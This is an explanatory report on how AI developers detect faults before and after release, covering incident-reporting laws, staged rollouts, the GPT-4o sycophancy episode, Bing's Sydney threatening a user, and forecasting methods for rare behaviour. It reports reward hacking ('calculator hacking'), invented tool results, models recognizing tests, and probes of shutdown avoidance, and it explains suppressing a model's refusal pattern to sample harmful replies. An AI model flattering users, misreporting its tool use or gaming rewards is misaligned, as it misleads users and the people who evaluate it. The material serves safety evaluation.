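Rules in the EU, California and New York limit how long a developer may wait before reporting a serious incident to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and companies can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

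| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No publication required |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same | No publication required |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days | Same | No publication required |
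| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same | No publication required |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized annual summary, from 2027 |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | No immediate publication required |
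| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |

All of these deadlines shorten the time between a developer learning of an incident and notifying an authority, but they start counting at slightly different moments. Under the EU code, the count starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the developer must first link the incident to the model to some degree. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York when the developer determines that one has occurred.

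Under the EU code, the developer must also send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The reports must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best available estimates. If the AI Office published those dates in bulk, they would be a far better source on discovery times than a handful of news stories.

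None of the three rules requires the developer to warn the organization its model attacked, although data-breach laws or contracts may. The public receives little information, and only after a delay. California even exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a journalist could not obtain one through a records request.

Such deadlines would have shortened the delay in reporting the Medicare breach, which OpenAI knew about by August 12 but didn't send its email about until September 10. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by August 15 (26 days earlier), the EU's five-day limit by August 17 (24 days earlier), and California's 15-day limit by August 27 (14 days earlier). None of them would have shortened the 54 days before August 12.

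None of the three rules clearly covered the breach. New York's was not yet in force. California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after the developer loses control of the model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that reads files on a statistics portal hardly fits any of these.

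The EU's category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to applying, but the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Even if the rule had applied, the report would have gone to EU authorities rather than the Australian government. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and other countries.

A universal jailbreak would usually not trigger a report either, unless someone used it to cause serious harm. The delay between discovering a jailbreak and disclosing it therefore still depends on the finder, the developer and any agreement they have signed.

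A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of a problem also does nothing to make developers look for problems, and a company that reviewed its records less often would face fewer deadlines. Anthropic took at most nine days to publish once it knew, so a reporting law would have changed little. Nearly all of its delay came earlier, when the evidence was in records that nobody had reviewed.

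The EU code addresses this in part by asking developers to search for incidents in sources such as news and police reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users to report them. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state. These provisions could shorten the time before the developer knows of a problem, which was the longest part of the wait in the Claude and Gemini cases and probably in the Medicare case.

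## What staged rollouts and A/B tests reveal before full scale

A developer can catch some problems before most people meet them by giving a new version to a few users first. Suppose the maker of a chat assistant that handles a billion messages a day has trained an update. It might proceed like this:

1. Software picks 1% of accounts at random to get the update, and another 1% as a comparison group that keeps the old version. It picks accounts rather than messages so that nobody's assistant changes in the middle of a conversation.
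2. Before the test begins, the developer chooses what to compare, such as thumbs-down ratings, how many users come back the next day, and how often an automated grader finds harmful advice.
3. The developer also fixes a *stopping rule*: how long the test will run, and which results would end it early.
4. If no such result appears, the update goes to 10% of accounts, then to half, then to everyone.
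5. The old version stays available throughout, so that the developer can carry out a *rollback*, which means returning everyone to it.

The developer needs to set the rule in advance because repeated checking produces false alarms. Someone who checks five times during a test, and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of stopping even if nothing has changed. Extra metrics have a similar effect. With 20 independent metrics and no real change, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. A false alarm about a possible harm may cause only a few days' delay, but a team that gets many of them will start to ignore them.

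### How many exposures a comparison needs

Suppose a behavior occurs at rate p₁ in the old version and p₂ in the new one, and each group, or *arm*, has n exposures. If the behavior is rare, the difference between the two observed rates typically varies by about √((p₁ + p₂)/n) by chance. At the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), a difference counts as real only if it is more than 1.96 times that large. To have an 80% chance of passing this threshold, known as 80% *power*, the true difference must be another 0.842 times that amount above it. Together that makes 2.802:

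p₂ − p₁ = 2.802 × √((p₁ + p₂)/n), so n ≈ 7.85(p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise in a problem's rate from 1 to 2 per 10,000 takes about 235,000 exposures per arm. A rise from 1 to 2 per million takes about 23.5 million. In both cases the developer would expect about 24 occurrences with the old version and 47 with the new one. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A rise from 1 to 1.1 per 10,000 takes 16.5 million exposures per arm, 70 times as many as a doubling.

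On a service with a billion messages a day, a 1% group produces 235,000 messages in about half an hour and 23.5 million in a little over two days. On a service with 100,000 messages a day, a 1% group would need 235 days and 64 years to produce the same numbers. A small developer has to give the update to a larger share of its users, or it can detect only big changes.

These figures assume that exposures are independent, but they often aren't. If each user sends 20 messages during the test and the outcomes for one user have a correlation of 0.1, each arm needs 2.9 times as many messages, or about 680,000 instead of 235,000.

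The formula also assumes that the developer recognizes every occurrence and has no false positives. If a grader catches every occurrence but also flags 1% of ordinary replies, a rise from 1 to 2 occurrences per 10,000 increases the share of flagged replies only from about 1.01% to 1.02%, and detecting it takes about 16 million exposures per arm. If employees check the flagged replies by hand, 235,000 exposures per arm are enough again, but the employees have to read about 2,400 replies from each arm.

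### What a 1% rollout saves

Any fault takes 100 times as long to occur when an update receives 1% of the traffic as when it receives all of it. Suppose a fault affects one in 100,000 messages, one in 1,000 occurrences leads to a report that reaches an engineer, and the developer needs two days after the first report to confirm the fault and withdraw the update.

| | Released to everyone | Released to 1% |
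|---|---|---|
| Occurrences a day | 10,000 | 100 |
| Mean wait for the first report | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| Occurrences before the first report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Occurrences in the next two days | 20,000 | 200 |
| Total | 21,000 | 1,200 |

The number of bad answers before the first report depends only on *q*, so it is the same in a small rollout as in a full release. A small rollout exposes fewer people to the fault while engineers work on it.

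Staged rollouts are slow to reveal faults. A week at 1% gives only as many exposures as 1 hour and 41 minutes of full release. A fault that would take a day to discover at full scale would take 100 days at 1%, and few developers would hold back an update that long. Staged rollouts are therefore best at catching common faults.

### How GPT‑4o's flattery passed its tests

The flattery that appeared in GPT‑4o in April 2025 was common, yet the checks before full release did not stop it. The update that introduced it combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory. According to OpenAI's account of May 2, each change had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

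OpenAI then tested the update, and it generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had published guidelines against flattery by its models. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also had expert testers, employees who spend a lot of time talking with each new model. Some felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

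Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test that measured ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

A few testers had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update whose metrics were good. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday, April 25.

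Users posted examples over the weekend. In one that VentureBeat (2025) describes, a user shared a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called it genius and suggested investing $30,000. In another, ChatGPT praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and started the rollback on Monday, April 28. It took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

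*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a New York Times investigation based on more than 40 interviews. OpenAI had tested several versions on users, and the one it chose, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people too much, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

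This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion never became part of the formal review. If the employees are right, people at OpenAI had noticed the problem before release, and the three days after the update would be how long public complaints took to change the company's mind.

### Would a bigger trial have helped?

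The case suggests that a common behavior can go unnoticed even in a large trial if no metric measures it, although OpenAI hasn't said how many people were in its A/B test. Even a small test could have been enough. If the share of excessively flattering replies had risen from 5% to 10%, measuring fewer than 500 replies per arm would have been enough to detect the increase. Even one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have been 50,000 people.

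The update's flattery may have improved its test results, since users tend to prefer agreeable answers. If so, a bigger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The test metrics were also too similar to the training signals. Thumbs-up ratings had become a reward signal, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the company had trained updates to GPT‑4o on users' choices in millions of comparisons between answers. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if it has become worse in other ways.

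Averages can also hide strong objections from a minority. Suppose 55% of users slightly prefer an update, 40% don't care, and 5% find it alarming. The update wins by eleven to one, but after a full release, that 5% would be 25 million people. They can post screenshots, and anyone who sees one can ask ChatGPT the same question and get a similar answer. During a small A/B test, users generally don't know that they have a different version, and a friend who tries the same question probably has the old one. This may be why the public objected within days to an update that had tested well.

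Another weakness of A/B tests is that they show only how a new version differs from the old one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG, the late March version that OpenAI went back to. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, the test would not have shown any flattery the two versions shared. Going back to GG also removed only what differed between them.

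To catch a fault that both versions share, a developer needs a fixed standard, such as a limit on how often the model may endorse a plainly bad idea. Anthropic developed one such test, an evaluation for sycophancy, in 2022.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. It planned to improve its A/B tests, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

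Volunteers know they have a new version and can describe what bothers them, which they can't do with a rating. But people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably more enthusiastic about chatbots than most users, so they might be slow to object to a friendlier one. A company that always defers to testers will also hold back good updates that they have a bad feeling about. If that happens with one good update in ten, it seems acceptable as long as the delay is a few days of further testing.

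Outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI kept these promises. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. In September, OpenAI began testing a system that moved sensitive conversations to a different model, one message at a time. It had mentioned the plan earlier, but its head of ChatGPT explained the test only after users reacted strongly, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes. He also said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, which helps with discovery because users who complain can then say which model gave the answer.

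### Bing's chatbot before its launch

A problem can also appear in a limited test without the developer learning of it. Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within days users reported that it had insulted and threatened them. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married.

Deepa Gupta, a user in India, had complained on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022 about similar behavior from a test version called Sydney. When she warned that she might report it, Sydney replied that nobody would listen to her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed", according to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those that users got after the launch.

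Another user wrote on the forum that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing, Semafor reported. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for web services, denied that anyone had complained of such behavior during a year of tests in several markets. He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some reports when it reviewed the feedback.

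A user had recognized the behavior and described it publicly on a website that Microsoft ran. For the last part of *q*, someone who could act on the report still had to read it. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) drew attention to the thread three months after Gupta wrote it.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that problems like those of the new Bing chatbot would be impossible to discover in the lab. That seems too strong, since Microsoft itself said that very long chats could confuse the model, and testers can hold long chats too. The company soon limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. Business Today (2023) reports that it took several months of work before people could have long conversations with the chatbot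 without unexpected outbursts.

How much the Indian test could have revealed depends on how similar the test version was to the one Microsoft launched. In 2023, Microsoft said it had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker, says that the company, after first denying it, confirmed testing OpenAI's GPT‑4 on Bing in India in 2022. The investigation also found that Microsoft ran the test without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. These accounts don't show which model Gupta was using. If it was an older one, her complaint was a weaker warning about the model Microsoft launched, though still worth following up.

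### What selected early users can reveal

In 2026, developers at first restricted access to some of their most capable models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra. These restrictions can limit misuse and also serve as a trial, but the developer chooses the users, so they are not a random sample of the public.

Selected users can be much better than the public at finding a model's problems in the kind of work they do. Suppose a model's early users are security teams. They check whether the software flaws it reports are real, and they have a contact at the developer. If one in five of the errors they encounter reaches the developer, compared with one in 10,000 from the public, each of their conversations is as useful as 2,000 public ones for finding errors in security work.

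The same million conversations may be poor evidence about other subjects. Suppose the model responds badly in one out of 1,000 conversations about loneliness, and conversations about loneliness make up 2% of public use but only 0.01% of security teams' use. A million public conversations would include about 20 bad ones, while a million from security teams would have a 90% chance of including none. If the teams saw none, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate of bad conversations in their own use, but not in the public's.

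Vetted organizations also have little reason to attack the model, and the version they use may have different safeguards from the public one. For example, the trusted partners who used Claude Mythos 5 could find faults it shared with Claude Fable 5, the public model, but they couldn't tell whether Fable 5's classifiers blocked too much or too little. Paid attackers or a bounty program can test those classifiers better.

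Restricted access may also end too soon to reveal much. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers could already use GPT‑6 Astra through ChatGPT Voice, which lets people talk to the assistant, six days after the model's release. Early users who only typed would never have encountered the triggers that come with speech, such as misheard words.

A developer can make early access more informative by choosing people who differ from one another. Adding a hundred teachers, nurses and retirees to a trial by security teams would reveal more than adding another hundred security teams. The participants would still have to use the model for long enough, because a developer can learn little from ten million conversations in a week about what happens to one person over several months.

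### Effects that take longer than the trial

Early users once gave OpenAI a clue about such a slow effect. In 2024, outside testers got early access to a ChatGPT feature with a more humanlike voice. They thanked the chatbot more often than before, and some told it at the end of the test that they would miss it. This led OpenAI to study, for the first time, how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being.

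OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most did worst. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because people who are already lonely or distressed may talk to a chatbot more.

The safety researchers suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and no one acted on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

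The study was too small to measure rare crises. After August 2025, OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a group of 981 people has an even chance of including at least one such person. To detect a rise from 7 to 8 per 10,000, a trial would need about 1.2 million people per arm. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by that autumn, so OpenAI could have run such a trial, but it would have had to check conversations for these signs. In the spring of 2025, the company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress.

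A two-week trial will miss an effect that appears only after a month of daily use, even with 100 million new users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. For some users, the effects lasted for weeks or months. These cases don't show how often such crises happen or what would have happened without ChatGPT. But OpenAI acknowledged soon after the April rollback that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

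A developer can keep a small comparison group on the old version after everyone else has the new one. With 800 million users, a 1% group has 8 million people, and the developer can compare the two groups for six months. It has to keep track of people who stop using the service, since those who were harmed may be among the first to leave. If one version is clearly doing harm, the developer has to stop the comparison and tell people. Frequent updates make the comparison harder, because the "new" version may have changed several times after a few months.

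Simulated conversations are faster. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT‑5 and GPT‑4o, used 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and two people graded the replies. A developer could run a test like that in a day, or replay past conversations with a new model. These methods can show whether a model starts to encourage a delusion by the twentieth message, but not what happens to a person who talks to it every evening for three months. The results can also go out of date within months if the developer changes the model, as happened in this audit.

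By the time a slow effect is clear, a rollback may be hard. OpenAI tried to retire GPT‑4o in August 2025, but many users objected, and it soon restored access for paying subscribers. It announced a second retirement for February 13, 2026. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports that officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT‑4o each day, but that could be hundreds of thousands of people. One of them told the newspaper that the model had talked him out of suicide.

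## Forecasting rare behavior before release

Even a small live trial exposes some users to a fault before the developer knows about it. Forecasting can reveal the fault before the model ships, which makes the discovery latency negative. Researchers have tried two methods. One measures how close a set of test prompts comes to producing a behavior, then extrapolates to far more prompts. The other gives the new model messages from people's past conversations with an older model and checks its replies.

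### Extrapolating from a small test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model will ever explain how to make a certain poison. The developer writes 1,000 prompts that ask for instructions, runs each one once, and gets 1,000 refusals. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 such prompts could still get the model to comply.

But some of those refusals are more reliable than others. One prompt might produce the instructions once in 10,000 tries, and another once in a trillion. The chance that a prompt produces them is its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability for every test prompt, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability among many more prompts.

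Say that the top 1% of the 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and that the best single prompt reaches 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. Going from the best of 100 prompts to the best of 1,000 has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its size. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase will shrink it by the same factor:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the best prompt | Basis |
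|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The full procedure uses ten prompts rather than two points:

1. Give each prompt a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability.
2. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest marks the top 1 in 1,000, the second highest the top 2 in 1,000, and so on.
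3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. For a deployment with n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Turn the score back into a probability: p = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

In the example, the scores at 100 and 1,000 prompts are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in prompts adds about 0.41. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1 no matter how far the line extends.

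Jones and colleagues call this the *Gumbel-tail method*, after a distribution that often describes the largest of many random values. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such maxima, they follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions, and only the Gumbel pattern gives this straight line. The argument for expecting that pattern here is an analogy with how a model's prediction errors shrink during training, so the straight line is an assumption that needs testing.

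A behavior can also become likely to appear across many prompts before any single prompt produces it reliably. In the example, answering a million prompts once each would produce about one set of instructions, although even the best prompt produces them only one time in 15.

### How accurate the extrapolations were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test and between 10,000 and 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. They could then compare each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the simulated deployment.

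With 900 test prompts and a deployment of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all test and deployment sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

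A forecast that underestimates is worse for safety than one that overestimates. The Gumbel-tail method, which fitted a line to the top ten scores, underestimated in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated in 72%.

Relying on ten prompts makes the forecast sensitive to luck. If the best prompt in the example had worked once in 30,000 tries rather than once in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 310 instead of 1 in 60. A threefold error in the test would therefore produce a roughly fivefold error in the forecast.

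In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would write one specific sentence revealing the dangerous information. They could calculate this without generating any replies, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The measurement leaves out the thousands of other wordings that could reveal the same information.

A smaller test used real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling each prompt 100 to 500 times and checking the replies for a telltale keyword. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which every test prompt worked less than half the time but some prompt in the larger set worked more than half the time.

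The method also worked on behavior that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields like sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. The researchers caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does on an open-ended task.

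These pretend deployments were at most a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 would extend the line more than twice as far on the logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale too, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of prompts.

### Measuring rare replies with fewer samples

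The fixed-sentence shortcut exists because sampling takes a lot of compute. A developer needs tens of thousands of replies to one prompt to measure an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 with any precision. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses less compute to measure the probability of *any* harmful reply.

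They first show that asking each question only once can miss most of the questions a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions without using jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once. After 10,000 answers per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

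Their method, *importance sampling*, uses an unsafe version of the model. A model represents each prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Angell and colleagues compare these numbers for harmful and harmless prompts to find the pattern associated with refusing, then partly remove that pattern while the model runs. The altered model refuses much less often. They sample its replies, and correct for the fact that it produces harmful ones too often:

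estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × [chance that the real model writes x] / [chance that the unsafe version writes x]

Here k is the number of replies, and h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose there is only one possible harmful reply. The real model writes it once in 10,000 times, and the unsafe version writes it half the time. Out of 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each is weighted by (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, which matches the real model's rate. If the developer had sampled 500 replies from the real model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

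The method works badly if the unsafe version misbehaves in a different style from the real model. The few replies that the real model might plausibly have written then get very large weights, and the estimate varies widely between runs. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the unsafe version to stay close to the real model, for instance by letting it write only the beginning of a reply before the real model writes the rest. This tuning lets them match the results of ordinary sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

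That saving is best established for the less rare behaviors. The comparison figures came from 10,000 ordinary replies, which have a 37% chance of missing a behavior with a probability of 1 in 10,000. When Angell and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful questions, they left out questions for which ordinary sampling found nothing. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling could not confirm.

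Rewording a question can make a harmful answer far more likely. The researchers had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to elicit harmful answers. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. A developer who tested only the original question would probably see no harmful answers in a hundred thousand runs, while a user who phrased it differently might get one within a few tries.

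Testing many wordings of a question helps forecast rare behavior. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewordings to predict how bad the worst of the other 70% would be, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most questions probably had versions in both groups. After release, users would also ask questions that the developer had never thought of.

Developers can use this method on their own models, but outsiders can't use it on closed models because it requires the weights. Researchers have tried it only on single replies from small models that don't write out their reasoning first. Like the extrapolation by Jones and colleagues, it requires somebody to name the behavior in advance, so neither method would have found ChatGPT's goblins unless someone had already thought to look for them.

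### Replaying past conversations

Replaying real conversations can reveal problems that nobody has named, because the prompts don't depend on what the developer expects to go wrong. OpenAI described its version, *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to that message and discard what came after.
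2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Settle on a fixed way of measuring each known kind of misbehavior, and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, measure real traffic in the same way and compare.

For example, suppose someone asked GPT‑5.2 for a train timetable and then for a cheaper route. The developer keeps both questions and the first answer, deletes the second answer, and has GPT‑5.4 write a new one.

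The replay covers only one reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. That may hold for the average rate of a behavior, but the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model. If the new model draws people into a delusion over fifty messages, its single reply to an old conversation could easily look harmless.

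Another advantage is that models rarely recognize replayed conversations as tests. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer before release than after. When OpenAI had GPT‑5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or a test, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labeled close to 100% of conventional tests as tests, often because of their format. These figures measure what the model can recognize when asked, not how much that recognition changes its behavior.

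Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. If an untested model can send emails and delete files during a replay, the test can cause the harm it is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and guessed which was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% after improvements to the simulation, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

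Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Estimates from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. That is fairly good for conversations from 2023 and 2024, but WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and may work less well for other companies' models.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested deployment simulation on four GPT‑5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 categories of misbehavior. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

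These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so they are less precise than they sound. They cover only the categories for which OpenAI had difficult prompts. If the cases were independent, 12 out of 13 would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no bad answers from any model and so predicted no change. With the smaller changes included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the two percentages without the number of cases.

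Forecasts of the rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger, according to OpenAI.

A harder test is to compare the simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT‑5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Before release, though, a developer doesn't know which rates will change that much.

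Here are six of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT‑5.2, the previous model | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | Found in GPT‑5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
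| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where the simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of false statements about tools. In the fourth row, it predicted that false statements of fact would fall by half, but they became more common.

Some of the forecasts for GPT‑5.4 were also made after its release. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation after the model was out and registered a new set on April 20. They didn't look at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. But a developer deciding whether to release GPT‑5.4 would have had only the first set, which was not clearly more accurate than the previous model's rates either.

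### Calculator hacking

The last row of the table shows the largest error. It covers a model's use of the web browser as a calculator, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the developer wanted.

The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT‑5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also implied that the behavior had almost disappeared since the previous model, when it had become three times as common.

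To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT‑5.4's own conversations with GPT‑5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. This difference explained most of the largest errors, including this one. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software used for real users, and say that OpenAI has since fixed this. The fix should improve the next forecasts, but this can't be checked until another model is released.

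Calculator hacking is also OpenAI's main evidence that the audit can find *new* problems. The behavior first appeared in GPT‑5.1, and OpenAI says the audit "would have surfaced" it before release. But OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it ran the audit on GPT‑5.1, and the behavior was the most common form of misalignment found in that model. Williams and colleagues themselves call this evidence limited.

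The audit of GPT‑5.4's real traffic found no new problems, so it couldn't show whether the method catches them. A better test would be to plant several unfamiliar behaviors in a model, each occurring at a different frequency, and have people who don't know about them run the audit.

### The detection floor

Replaying conversations reveals only the behaviors that occur in the replays. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it happens in a million replays is about 9.5% (1 − e^(−0.1)).

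| Rate | Expected occurrences in a million replays | Chance of at least one | Occurrences a day at 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Nearly 100% | 250,000 |
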